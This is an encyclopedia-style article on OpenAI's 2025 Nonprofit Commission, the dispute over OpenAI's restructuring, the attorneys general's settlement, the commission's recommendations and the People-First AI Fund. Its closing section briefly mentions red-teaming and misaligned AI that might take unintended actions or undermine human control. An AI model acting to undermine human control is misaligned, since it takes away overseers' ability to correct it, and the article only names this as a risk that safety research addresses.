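# OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission and the People-First AI Fund

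## OpenAI's nonprofit and the restructuring dispute before April 2025

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission was a temporary panel that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, convened in April 2025 to get outside advice on what its nonprofit arm should do. The panel reported in July 2025, and a day later OpenAI promised $50 million to community organizations through what became the People-First AI Fund. OpenAI added another $50 million in 2026. Both the commission and the fund date from a dispute over OpenAI's legal form, in which Californian charities and foundations were pressing the state to move the nonprofit's assets entirely out of OpenAI's control.

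Most of the fund's first money went to unrestricted grants, which a charity may spend on any of its charitable work. The recipients worked in areas such as civic engagement, AI literacy and workforce development, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The money did not go to safety research, the study of how to make advanced AI systems behave as intended and to detect and prevent serious harm from them.

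### A charity that came to control a company

OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, registered it in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware and ran it from California. Its certificate of incorporation, which critics later quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its charitable purposes and bars any private person from profiting from its income or assets. Its purpose at that time was to fund AI research and release the results for the public benefit, as open source "when applicable".

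In 2020 the nonprofit rewrote this clause, dropped the reference to open source and adopted its current mission, which is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The new clause covers AI research, the safe development and distribution of the technology, and related educational, economic and safety policy work. A grant for AI classes at a public library and a grant to a laboratory that tests models for deception could both fit under it, so the mission alone does not determine what the nonprofit should fund.

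The nonprofit is a public charity for tax purposes, so it does not have to follow the rule requiring U.S. private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year.

OpenAI's nonprofit raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, along with computing credits, according to OpenAI's (2024) announcement of its restructuring plan. By 2019 its leaders estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, far more than donors were likely to give, so that year the board created a for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary had an unusual structure. The nonprofit's board governed it, and OpenAI capped the returns that investors and employees could earn. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Most of the staff and the research moved into the subsidiary, which raised over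 $100 million and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit received its own capped stake in exchange for the assets it transferred, at a fair market value based on an independent valuation. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit therefore owned that stake, the claim on profits above the caps, and the right to control the business. It was doubtful how much the two financial interests would ever pay. The critics, relying on press reports because the contracts were not fully public, calculated that the nonprofit would get 2 percent of profits until Microsoft had collected about $92 billion. OpenAI's own projections showed no profit before 2029.

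The nonprofit was tiny. Its tax filing for 2023 listed two employees, three voting directors and about $5 million in contributions. Its net assets at the end of that year were about $21.1 million, which Fortune (2024) compared with the $6.6 billion that the company raised in October 2024. The nonprofit made about $7.5 million in grants in 2024, but its main job was to govern the company. Its balance sheet cannot have included its interests in the company at anything near the prices investors were paying for theirs, and the later dispute was about this gap in value.

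The nonprofit's control had also been tested in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all the employees backed him, Microsoft put pressure on the board, and he returned within days, while directors who had voted against him left. Critics took this as proof that the board could not use its legal powers when they conflicted with investors' interests. OpenAI's lawyers drew the opposite conclusion, pointing to the five independent directors who joined in the following months and to a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. At least once, the nonprofit's legal control had not given it control in practice, which is why critics would later refuse to treat a promise of nonprofit control as enough.

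### The December 2024 plan

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Directors of this type of Delaware company must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's reason was again that it needed capital, which investors were willing to supply on the scale required, but only in exchange for conventional equity. Fortune reported that the company had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

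Under the plan, the new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up that role and receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own leadership and staff and do charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

Critics faulted both the public benefit corporation and the nonprofit in the plan. The petitioners pointed out that under Delaware law only holders of a substantial block of shares can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and that its directors owe the public no duty. They read the form as allowing a company to do good but requiring very little of it. The open-letter campaign Not For Private Gain objected that the plan left a separate philanthropic nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety or security. That is a fair reading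 of the announcement, which named safety as part of OpenAI's overall mission but not among the nonprofit's tasks. The three sectors it listed were examples, not a complete list. Still, months before any commission existed, OpenAI already envisioned a charity that would give mostly to causes other than safety.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors sell its assets for too little, so American states leave that task to their attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news of the planned conversion, and hired the investment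 bank Moelis to analyze the deal. She focused on whether the safety mission would come before profit, whether the nonprofit would keep control, and whether it would be treated fairly, both financially and in access to the technology.

Under California's charity supervision act, the state attorney general supervises charitable assets in California, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets there. The act is the legal basis for the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The Markup (2025) reported that on December 6, 2024, a deputy of Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to OpenAI to ask how it meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and cited the clause that irrevocably dedicates them to its charitable purpose.

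Lawyers could argue about which state's law should prevail. The petitioners thought California had the stronger connection because OpenAI had built up its assets there. OpenAI's lawyers declined to address the question while they were still in talks with both offices. In practice, the two offices coordinated. They had leverage even without winning a lawsuit, because an objection alone could have delayed a restructuring that billions of dollars of investment depended on.

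### EyesOnOpenAI and the health-insurer precedent

The most organized pressure on Bonta came from a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI. Its leaders were the San Francisco Foundation, a large community foundation headed by Fred Blackwell, and LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit headed by Orson Aguilar that works to close the Latino wealth gap. In January 2025, the two organizations and 25 other signatories asked Bonta to act. More than 50 organizations backed the formal petition that followed on April 9, and the coalition later grew to more than 60. Its members were foundations, labor unions, and civil-rights, housing and community groups. No AI safety institute was among the petitioners. OpenAI later subpoenaed several members in its litigation with Musk.

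Their model was how California had handled the conversion of nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. Regulators pressed it to give the public something in return, and it put more than $3 billion in cash and shares into two new independent foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. When the insurer Health Net converted, it endowed the California Wellness Foundation with $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the new company's stock. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025) gives these figures. The heads of the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, both created through these conversions, signed the January letter and the petition asking for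 the same treatment of OpenAI.

Blackwell told reporters that the coalition did not oppose conversions as such. "We really just want to make sure that the assets are properly accounted for", he said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, and he wanted an independent entity to come out at the other end. In the petition the coalition asked Bonta to investigate, with forensic accounting, and then to sue in order to:

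- stop the restructuring until he had resolved all concerns about assets, control and purpose;
- obtain a full valuation of the charitable assets, including the value of the right to control OpenAI, at no less than the $97.4 billion that a group led by Musk had offered for them in February 2025;
- transfer all of those assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI.

In Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025), coalition members spoke of "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets, but that figure was a valuation of OpenAI as a whole, including investors' shares. The minimum estimate of $97.4 billion was based on an actual bid, which OpenAI dismissed as a sham by a competitor.

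The coalition's legal argument against OpenAI's drift toward commerce would, if applied evenly, also limit how much of OpenAI's wealth could go to general community needs with no link to AI. The coalition relied on California cases in which courts held that a charity's assets must serve its own particular purposes. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), for example, a hospital corporation could not use its assets to fund medical clinics, however desirable the clinics were. The coalition did not ask for the money to go to general community needs. It wanted the assets to go to charities able to advance OpenAI's original purposes, and it cited OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband a team working on long-term AI risks as evidence that the nonprofit had strayed from those purposes. It did not say how much of the money should go to safety.

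### From the petition to the settlement

OpenAI at first replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit, not selling it, and pointed to the advisory commission it had just announced. On May 5, 2025, it dropped the most contested part of the plan. The nonprofit would stay in control and also become a large shareholder in the new corporation. OpenAI attributed the change to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, and Jennings also credited prompting from her and Bonta. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition counted itself among the driving forces behind the change. Its share of the credit is hard to measure because Jennings had been reviewing the plan since October 2024 and Bonta's office had sent its questions before the coalition's first letter.

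The reversal gave OpenAI's lawyers their best answer to the health-insurer comparison when they responded to the petition on May 15. They wrote that there was no longer any conversion of the nonprofit to compare, and that the 1990s cases had relied on California statutes specific to health facilities. The statutes are a real difference, but the lawyers' first argument used the terms of the May plan to answer a complaint about the December plan, and it did not address the demand for independence. Blackwell had said on the day of the reversal that this demand was still unmet. In a statement in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, he described the fundamental problem as "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit" and called for a public trust wholly separate from any for-profit interest.

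In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to object to the restructuring. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company, now OpenAI Group. Those directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit exchanged its old interests for 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, though one more had to leave the company's board within a year. The assets did not pass to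 an independent charity, and the conditions did not set a minimum for grants or list causes to fund.

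## The commission's mandate, members and consultation, April to July 2025

OpenAI announced the Commission on April 2, 2025, a week before the coalition filed its petition with Bonta. Under the December plan, which was still OpenAI's plan at the time, the Commission would have advised a nonprofit that made grants but no longer ran OpenAI.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI (2025) first announced that its board had directed the company to convene a group of experts. The group would help OpenAI's philanthropy understand "the most urgent and intractable problems nonprofits face" and collect views from people in health, science, education and public services, particularly in California. It had 90 days to report to the board, which would consider the advice as it reshaped the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025". SoftBank's deadline for the restructuring was the end of 2025.

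On April 15, OpenAI (2025) named the commission's members and described their mandate in more detail. The members would gather input on how OpenAI's philanthropy could "address long-term systemic issues" while considering the promise and risks of AI. They would also give the board non-binding advice on a public consultation that included affected communities and "everyday people" as well as nonprofit leaders.

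The mandate covered only philanthropy. OpenAI did not ask the Commission who should control the company or what the nonprofit's assets were worth, which were the coalition's two main questions. OpenAI did not mention safety research in either announcement.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the effort would give nonprofits AI tools and free up other donors' money by reducing charities' spending on overhead and staff. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, quoted the post and wondered whether charities would end up buying the products that had made OpenAI rich.

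### The five members

OpenAI appointed four advisors and a convener, and all five signed the final report.

- Dolores Huerta, who had just turned 95, co-founded the United Farm Workers union with Cesar Chavez in 1962. The foundation she started in 2002 trains community organizers in California.
- Monica Lozano had been publisher and editor of *La Opinión*, the largest Spanish-language newspaper in the United States, and had led the College Futures Foundation, which works to get low-income Californians into college. She had also chaired the University of California's board of regents, and she sat on the board of Apple.
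- Robert Ross, a physician and former public health official, had recently retired after more than two decades as head of the California Endowment, one of the foundations that came out of the Blue Cross conversion.
- Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor, was a longtime Republican fundraiser and a former co-chairman of the ONE Campaign, the anti-poverty group associated with the singer Bono.
- Daniel Zingale, the convener, had advised California governors of both parties and run the state department that oversees managed health care. He had also been a senior vice president at the California Endowment.

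Ross and Zingale came from a foundation whose current head had signed the petition against OpenAI. The members had credibility with the company's critics, and Oliver connected the group to Republicans.

None of the five was an AI researcher, and their published biographies show no work on AI safety or AI policy. The newsletter Obsolete wrote at the time that they had "no clear experience in AI governance" but deep connections to California. Science was one of the four fields in the mandate, but the closest any member came to a scientific background was Ross's medical training. The members were well chosen to answer OpenAI's question about the needs of charities and the communities they serve. But they would have had to rely on outside groups or OpenAI's staff to judge which safety research deserved money.

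In Click2Houston's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025), Zingale said the group wanted ordinary people, and the local nonprofits they turn to for help, to be able to use AI's power themselves. He said that if AI was going to bring either a renaissance or a dark age, these people should tip the scale.

### How the consultation worked

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) spent three months collecting opinions. It held seven community listening sessions and sent organizations written requests for input. The members and their team also talked individually with acquaintances, colleagues and organizations. The Commission left these people and organizations out of its published list of participants but offered to supply their names on request.

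All the sessions the Commission quotes were Californian. Some took place in, or drew people from, the Central Valley, the rural north, Southern California and the Inland Empire, a region east of Los Angeles. Others involved the San Francisco Foundation and an interfaith leadership council. The Commission acknowledged that AI is a global force but said it had started where its members' roots were deepest. This focus fit its mandate, although OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity.

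At the session in the rural north, someone asked whether a share of the money companies make from personal data could go to the nonprofit or to the people the data came from. Participants in the Inland Empire discussed using AI to help young people move from school into careers, and the interfaith group wanted significant funding for teaching communities how to use AI and what to be wary of. At the Southern California session, one speaker wanted communities to help govern how OpenAI distributes its money, in addition to any payment they received. In an Associated Press article, Zingale said that many people liked OpenAI's mission but felt they knew little about how AI is developed and who makes the important choices.

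The Commission reported that it had engaged with more than 500 individuals and 100 organizations, and that these institutions "represent over 7 million Americans". The 7 million figure describes the institutions' reach, and presumably combines the members of participating unions and congregations with the people whom the charities and public agencies serve. The Commission did not explain how it calculated the total or whether it had allowed for overlap, such as a union member whose family also uses a food bank.

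OpenAI also gave the Commission what the members called "unfettered access" to its most senior AI researchers. The members told the board that, after spending considerable time with OpenAI's people, they trusted that the company's commitment to its mission was deep. They did not name the researchers or say what they asked them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the talks covered the risks of advanced AI or mainly its uses. The only project by OpenAI staff that the Commission described in any detail concerned care for patients with hepatitis C.

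### Who took part

The participant list in the report's appendix has about 150 entries, some of them duplicates. Most are Californian community, labor and faith groups, such as the San Francisco Labor Council, the Yolo Food Bank, the Episcopal Diocese of Los Angeles and a Teamsters local. The list also includes clinics, community colleges, arts groups and foundations. A few entries are from outside California, including the Clinton Foundation and Zip Code Wilmington, a coding school in Delaware.

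Several participants had ties to the members or to OpenAI. The organizations the Commission said it had heard from included Huerta's foundation, her old union, and the foundations that Ross and Lozano had led. Another participant, the Hidden Genius Project, trains young people of color in technology and entrepreneurship. OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta in May that the project was one of the company's partners. Its representative, Brandon Nicholson, nevertheless told the Commission that communities reduced to saying "we hope they listen" had already lost.

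The Commission also heard from opponents. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that every organization behind the petition had been sent the request for input. The appendix lists the San Francisco Foundation, LatinoProsperity and PICO California, a faith-based organizing network in the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. LatinoProsperity took part although its head, Orson Aguilar, had called the Commission "a calculated distraction" from OpenAI's use of nonprofit assets for private gain.

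Six of the participants work mainly on the risks or the governance of AI:

- the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on how to keep advanced AI systems acting as their developers intend;
- AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that writes scenarios of rapid AI progress;
- The Future Society, which works on AI governance;
- Encode AI, an advocacy group that young people founded;
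- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which uses the law to make new technology safer;
- AI Now, an institute that studies the power of AI companies and the social effects of their products.

Among the organizations that took part, only the Alignment Research Center has technical safety research as its main work, so the safety field was a very small part of the consultation.

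Little is known about what these six groups told the Commission. The Commission published no submissions, attributed none of its quotations to them, and did not say which groups had written in and which had attended a session. It listed LASST and Encode AI together on one line, which suggests a joint submission. LASST, Encode AI, The Future Society and AI Futures Project do not appear to have published anything they sent. The Commission's many recommendations included independent safety research, but the idea cannot be traced to any of these groups.

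The general aims of two of the groups are better documented. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI and Tyler Whitmer of LASST were two of the three main writers of the Not For Private Gain letter, which opposed the restructuring. In June, while the Commission was still at work, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, asked the attorneys general for a charter that would explicitly put the new corporation's mission ahead of profit. They also asked for independent enforcement of that priority, either by the attorneys general or by a commission of AI experts. They did not discuss grants.

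The closest thing to a public submission came from Ekō, an international campaign group that also appears in the appendix. Ekō's *Tell the OpenAI Commission* page gave supporters talking points for emails to the members. One asked the members to include "board oversight over philanthropic activity" in their recommendations. Ekō and LASST were thus both concerned with who could hold OpenAI to its mission, which was outside the Commission's mandate. If the other AI groups shared this concern, their input would have done little to steer the charity's grants toward safety research, because they were not mainly asking for grants.

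### The May decision on control

On May 5, less than three weeks after naming the Commission's members, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the company. The members were now advising a charity that would still appoint the company's directors, so the charity's governance also mattered to people outside philanthropy.

The timing makes it unlikely that the consultation produced the decision. In a letter to employees published that day (OpenAI, 2025), Altman credited others with the decision and mentioned the "newly appointed nonprofit commissioners" only among the people OpenAI would work with on the details. He expected their ideas to focus on a more democratic AI future and on health, education, public services and scientific discovery, so OpenAI had left the Commission's assignment largely unchanged. When the Commission argued in July that AI was too consequential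 for private companies alone to govern, it was supporting a decision that OpenAI had announced ten weeks earlier.

### How independent the Commission was

The Commission reported that some of the communities it visited were skeptical of the process. It attributed this to "long histories of extractive research and symbolic inclusion", meaning that outsiders had often collected people's views and given them little in return. A common worry in the sessions and written responses was that consultation comes too late, after decisions have been made. The Commission did not say which communities had objected or how many.

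Outside critics were blunter. Aguilar told Obsolete that OpenAI was reacting to his coalition's campaign and trying to look as though it was listening. In the same newsletter, an unnamed former OpenAI employee said the emphasis on California felt like "a bribe" to the state's nonprofit sector, which might otherwise fight the restructuring. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, accepted that the philanthropy could do a lot of good, but objected that OpenAI seemed to be turning its nonprofit into a typical corporate foundation and abandoning its original purpose.

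The dates only partly support Aguilar's account. OpenAI announced the Commission before the petition, so the petition cannot have prompted it, though the coalition had been pressing Bonta since January. OpenAI's lawyers provided stronger evidence in a May 15 letter to Bonta, in which they used the Commission as part of the company's legal defense two months before it had recommended anything. They wrote that OpenAI had increased its contact with nonprofits and created the Commission to further its mission, "especially in the face of such detractors", meaning Musk and other powerful critics. They also listed the members' Californian credentials at length.

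A company can use a panel in this way even if the panel does honest work. The Commission's members did take some care over their independence. Zingale said they had decided early on to have no contact with Altman, although they quoted him in the report. The Commission also said it had initiated every engagement. It went well beyond its mandate by advising on the board's duties, conflicts of interest and the fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets, which was one of the coalition's main concerns. But because the members avoided Altman, they never questioned the executive with the most influence over what OpenAI would do with their advice.

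OpenAI chose the Commission's members and set their question and deadline. The Commission appears to have been free to write what it liked, but it could not make OpenAI act on its report. Neither OpenAI's announcements nor the report disclosed whether the members received a fee or who paid for the consultation.

The Commission dated its cover letter July 16, and OpenAI released the report the next day. OpenAI's board called the panel independent and its findings "valuable input", and promised to keep listening, but did not commit to any of the recommendations. In April OpenAI had described the findings as a milestone in an "ongoing" feedback process, but the Commission disbanded after reporting and, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, has no continuing role in overseeing the foundation. OpenAI later subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation,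 which had taken part in the consultation. Ross, a former member of the Commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

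## What the July 2025 report recommended

In its 35-page report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*, the Commission advised OpenAI's nonprofit to fund community organizations, educate the public about AI and give the communities it serves some control over its grants. The Commission also asked it to fund independent safety research, but gave this request much less space and left it out of the ten final recommendations. Much of the report's language is abstract. The members wrote of "narrative infrastructure", "civic imagination" and "relational repair" without always explaining what a grant for these things would pay for, though their examples are clearer.

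### The three pillars and the "People Sector"

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit based its advice on three aims, which it called pillars. One was to close the gap in economic opportunity by directing money toward the workers, caregivers and communities that AI is most likely to harm. Beyond retraining, the commission suggested cooperatives and an "AI dividend". It did not define the dividend, but the term presumably means paying people a share of the wealth that AI produces.

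Another main recommendation was AI literacy. The Commission described the ability to interpret and question AI as a civic capacity, as essential to democracy as voting or speech. Public education would therefore teach people how to recognize disinformation, scrutinize AI systems and influence decisions about them, as well as how to use a chatbot.

The remaining aim was to change how philanthropy works. Communities had told the commission's members that foundations often protect their own reputations while charities compete for scarce money and make a show of deserving it. The members wanted the nonprofit to answer to the communities it serves and to let them help decide where its money goes.

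Much of this work would fall to what the Commission called the "People Sector", a term covering unions, congregations, cultural groups and community organizations. The members described these groups as "the relational infrastructure of democracy", on the view that democracy depends on them since people learn to act together in them. The Commission also used the term "common sector" for an arena where private companies and the public share responsibility for AI. Zingale told Newsday that the nonprofit model makes such a sector possible, and the members hoped OpenAI's nonprofit would be the prototype.

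The members argued that a charity with a mission about artificial general intelligence should pay for community organizing because the risk of AI "goes beyond misalignment and toward amplification", meaning that AI could worsen existing exploitation, inequality and isolation. If so, a town with a strong union and a trusted local newspaper will cope better with AI, and a grant to the union helps make AI beneficial. The members supported this view with quotations from participants, not with research. It is plausible for harms that depend on how employers, landlords and governments use AI, but less convincing for harms that arise because an AI system does something its developers never intended. It is also broad enough to justify a grant to almost any community group, so it would not have helped the board choose among them.

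### The ten priorities

The Commission listed ten areas for funding and gave examples for each.

| Priority | Examples of what the nonprofit could fund |
|---|---|
| 1. Democratic infrastructure and local power | Organizing networks that gather public input on AI; technology fellows in local government |
| 2. Economic agency | Retraining cooperatives; AI apprenticeships in unions and job centers; fairness in employment algorithms |
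| 3. Human-centered use of AI in core sectors | Tools that help tenants anticipate eviction and find legal aid; research on young people's mental health |
| 4. Narrative infrastructure and social fabric | Digital studios and groups of influencers offering civic education, youth storytelling and role models for young men |
| 5. Arts and cultural power | Art cooperatives, local museums and regional cultural hubs |
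| 6. AI literacy | Artists, educators and faith leaders who explain AI in accessible language; classes in libraries and schools |
| 7. Safety as a civic standard | Centers where civil society groups test AI systems for dangerous behavior |
| 8. Trust-building and community consent | Offline meeting places free of algorithms |
| 9. Alternative economic and civic models | An AI dividend in a tribal or rural region that has lost jobs to automation; data trusts; AI-free parks |
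| 10. Environmental stewardship | Open-source tools for adapting to climate change; groups that study AI's ecological harms |

Some of these projects would need a lot of technical work. A tool that warns tenants about eviction, for instance, needs reliable data and lawyers who can take the cases it finds. A data trust manages people's data on their behalf, and residents would govern the proposed one. The proposal responds to participants' complaints that companies profit from personal data without paying for it.

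Other projects have little to do with building or studying AI. Zingale told Newsday that the members had recommended funding theater, art and health because the nonprofit should spend some of its money on "human to human activities". Huerta had argued that community music and theater can help heal fear and division. When she discussed the Commission's work in Radio Bilingüe's *OpenAI consults with communities on the use of AI* (2025), she emphasized respect for work, the risk that people will lose their jobs to AI, and the need to educate the community.

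### How the nonprofit should make its grants

The commission recommended that the nonprofit fund trusted local institutions for several years at a time. Open calls and competitions would bring in new ideas, and a reserve of money and staff would let the nonprofit react quickly to events such as a viral disinformation campaign. Regional hubs of community foundations and grassroots groups would help set funding priorities. A "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others would help charities use AI.

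The Commission also recommended that employees who decide on grants serve limited terms and that staff spend part of their time in community organizing, mutual aid or direct services. It advised the nonprofit to hire people from the communities most harmed by technological change and to consider opening offices in rural, tribal and inland areas. It also called for the nonprofit's top executives to be human. Zingale told Newsday that this recommendation was serious and "a sign of the times".

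The nonprofit would publish its selection criteria and a dashboard of its grants, including where the money went, so that outsiders could check its work. Each year it would report its mistakes as well as its successes. It would also explain how public input had changed its decisions, or why it had not.

The members wanted the nonprofit to use AI in its own work, for example to summarize listening sessions and grantee feedback. They also suggested using it for "measuring shifts in identity formation and ideological movement over time". This is an odd suggestion from a group that repeatedly warned about surveillance, although the members said communities must share control of all such tools.

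Some of the advice was for the company rather than the charity. If OpenAI created a social media platform or tools for distributing content, the Commission wanted it to promote accurate information, be open about how it ranks and moderates posts, and protect users' right to dissent.

### Governance and the first three recommendations

OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the commission's members considered this oversight an asset that should continue after the restructuring. They wrote that the nonprofit's directors must put the public mission first and that it needs enough money to run its own programs permanently. They also called for strict rules on conflicts of interest, protection from interference by the for-profit business, and regular public reports with evidence of progress on the mission.

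The first three of the ten recommendations overlap considerably. In Recommendation 1, the Commission proposed a binding "People-First Mission and Values Charter" to govern everything from grants and hiring to platform design. Recommendation 2 was to invest the nonprofit's capital in line with its mission and ensure its assets were valued fairly. Recommendation 3 was to make the nonprofit independent and guarantee it ongoing funding from the company.

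These requests were milder than those of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. The Commission did not propose moving the assets to an independent charity or ask for separate boards. A director who sat on both boards could claim to meet its standard of loyalty, and after October 2025 nearly all the nonprofit's directors sat on both. Ekō had complained that OpenAI had given no details of any legally enforceable power the nonprofit's board would have over the company's daily operations. The Commission agreed that governance should be "enforceable through law" but suggested no new legal power. It did not mention a power to stop the release of a dangerous model, which became part of the October settlement.

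### The remaining recommendations

Recommendations 4 to 7 concern the People Sector. The fourth and broadest was to make a sustained investment in "the systems of everyday life", including local organizing, education, health care, housing, public transportation, water and energy. The members urged the nonprofit to take on problems that established foundations might consider too difficult or unproven.

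Recommendation 6 was to fund AI education through schools, libraries, congregations and online communities, with help from teachers, artists and clergy. Recommendation 7 was to adopt the Commission's new style of philanthropy, including long-term grants, incentives for charities to cooperate and term limits for staff.

Under the last three recommendations, the nonprofit would make stabilizing grants to trusted groups and run open calls (Recommendation 8), keep its reserve for rapid response and experiments (Recommendation 9), and create formal channels for community advice and dissent (Recommendation 10). The members presented the ten recommendations as a package, but only the emergency fund was a specific program that OpenAI could start almost immediately.

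### The emergency fund

In Recommendation 5, the Commission asked for an "emergency stabilizer for the civic ecosystem", a fund to keep community organizations going while the nonprofit worked on longer-term changes. The members called it a "critical stopgap" and stressed that it did not replace their other recommendations.

The commission's reason was that communities had lost philanthropic support over the past year for youth organizing, local media, housing, labor partnerships and other work. It did not name the funders who had pulled back, but there was a recent example in California. In May 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, told some housing and homelessness groups that it would not renew their grants, according to The Mercury News' *Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropy quietly cuts funding for affordable housing, homelessness groups*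 (2025). Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation called the decision "devastating" because it coincided with federal cuts.

Public funding was also shrinking. *A third of U.S. nonprofits that serve communities lost government funding* (2025), published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, describes a nationally representative survey of 2,737 nonprofits by researchers working with the Urban Institute. About a third of those providing services reported disruptions to their government funding in the first half of 2025. Twenty-one percent had lost a grant or contract, 27 percent had faced delays or freezes, and 6 percent had received stop-work orders. The survey came out three months after the Commission reported and measured government funding, not philanthropy, but it supports the members' view that many charities were in immediate trouble.

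The Commission suggested four groups of recipients:

- local organizations that communities already trust;
- movement-building groups that had lost money when philanthropic funding became unstable;
- organizations that could respond quickly to new harms, gaps in support or disinformation;
- community health, climate work and "critical scientific innovation".

A charity would not have to work on AI to qualify under any of these headings. A food bank or youth group could receive money simply because it was important to its community and at risk of closing. The members did not discuss how such grants would fit the nonprofit's charitable purpose, although the coalition's petition had relied on court cases that limit a charity's spending to its specific purposes. An AI safety laboratory might have applied under scientific innovation or new harms, but the members clearly had other recipients in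 mind.

The members wanted the nonprofit to launch the fund "swiftly" and avoid slow grant cycles, opaque reviews and excessive caution. They also wanted community partners to help design it, while the nonprofit would remain in charge. They did not explain how to reconcile these demands, though serious consultation takes time and the nonprofit had almost no staff. OpenAI nevertheless responded within a day, writing in *A $50 million fund to build with communities* that it was "answering the call from the Commission" for immediate support.

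### Where safety appears

At the end of their cover letter, the members urged the board to strengthen the nonprofit's "unwavering commitment to safety and accountability". They explained what this would involve under Priority 7, "Embed Safety as a Civic Standard", in two short paragraphs and an example. They asked the nonprofit to fund independent safety research, to support adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave) by "trusted actors", and to make the evaluation and use of AI tools more transparent.

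The word "safety" does not appear in the governance principles or in any of the ten recommendations. In Recommendation 4, the members asked for investment in line with their funding priorities, which they listed as community organizing, power for workers, "ethical deployment" of AI, storytelling and media, public education, experiments in civic life, and a healthy democracy.

The members may not have meant to exclude safety research. They referred to the priorities as a whole before giving their list, so the list may be only a summary, and "ethical deployment" could include some safety work. They also left out the arts, community consent and the environment, but the recommendations cover all three elsewhere: artists help teach the public about AI in Recommendation 6, climate groups are eligible for emergency grants, and communities get formal ways to object in Recommendation 10. No recommendation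 covers safety research in this way. The closest are suggestions to invest in "ethical algorithmic tooling" and to make emergency grants to address new harms. The members also didn't include safety research among their criteria for judging OpenAI a year later.

The members asked for safety research under Priority 7, which a board could have cited if it wanted to fund that work. The request does not appear in the ten recommendations, so a board working only from those would have missed it.

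### Civic safety and technical alignment

The Commission seems to use "civic standard" to mean a standard that the public helps to set and enforce, though it did not define the term. Safety in this sense means developing AI in line with public values, resisting commercial pressure to neglect harm, and giving civil society a role in preventing misuse. The members said the goal was to protect people's everyday dignity, autonomy and agency. Beside this priority, they quoted a participant worried about companies scraping people's stories and about "algorithmic eviction".

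The Commission's example was a "red-teaming hub" run by civil society groups. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe red-teaming in *What Is AI Safety?* as a form of adversarial testing in which the tester plays an ill-intentioned user. The Commission wanted technology ethicists, unions and human rights groups to take part. A union might examine software that screens job applicants and notice unfair patterns that the developer's engineers had missed.

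OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* distinguishes three types of failure: people misusing AI, AI disrupting society, and AI being misaligned. The Commission's civic approach mainly addresses the first two. Technical alignment research deals with the third, in which a system does not act in line with the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. A misaligned system might take actions for its user that have unintended consequences, or it might undermine human control.

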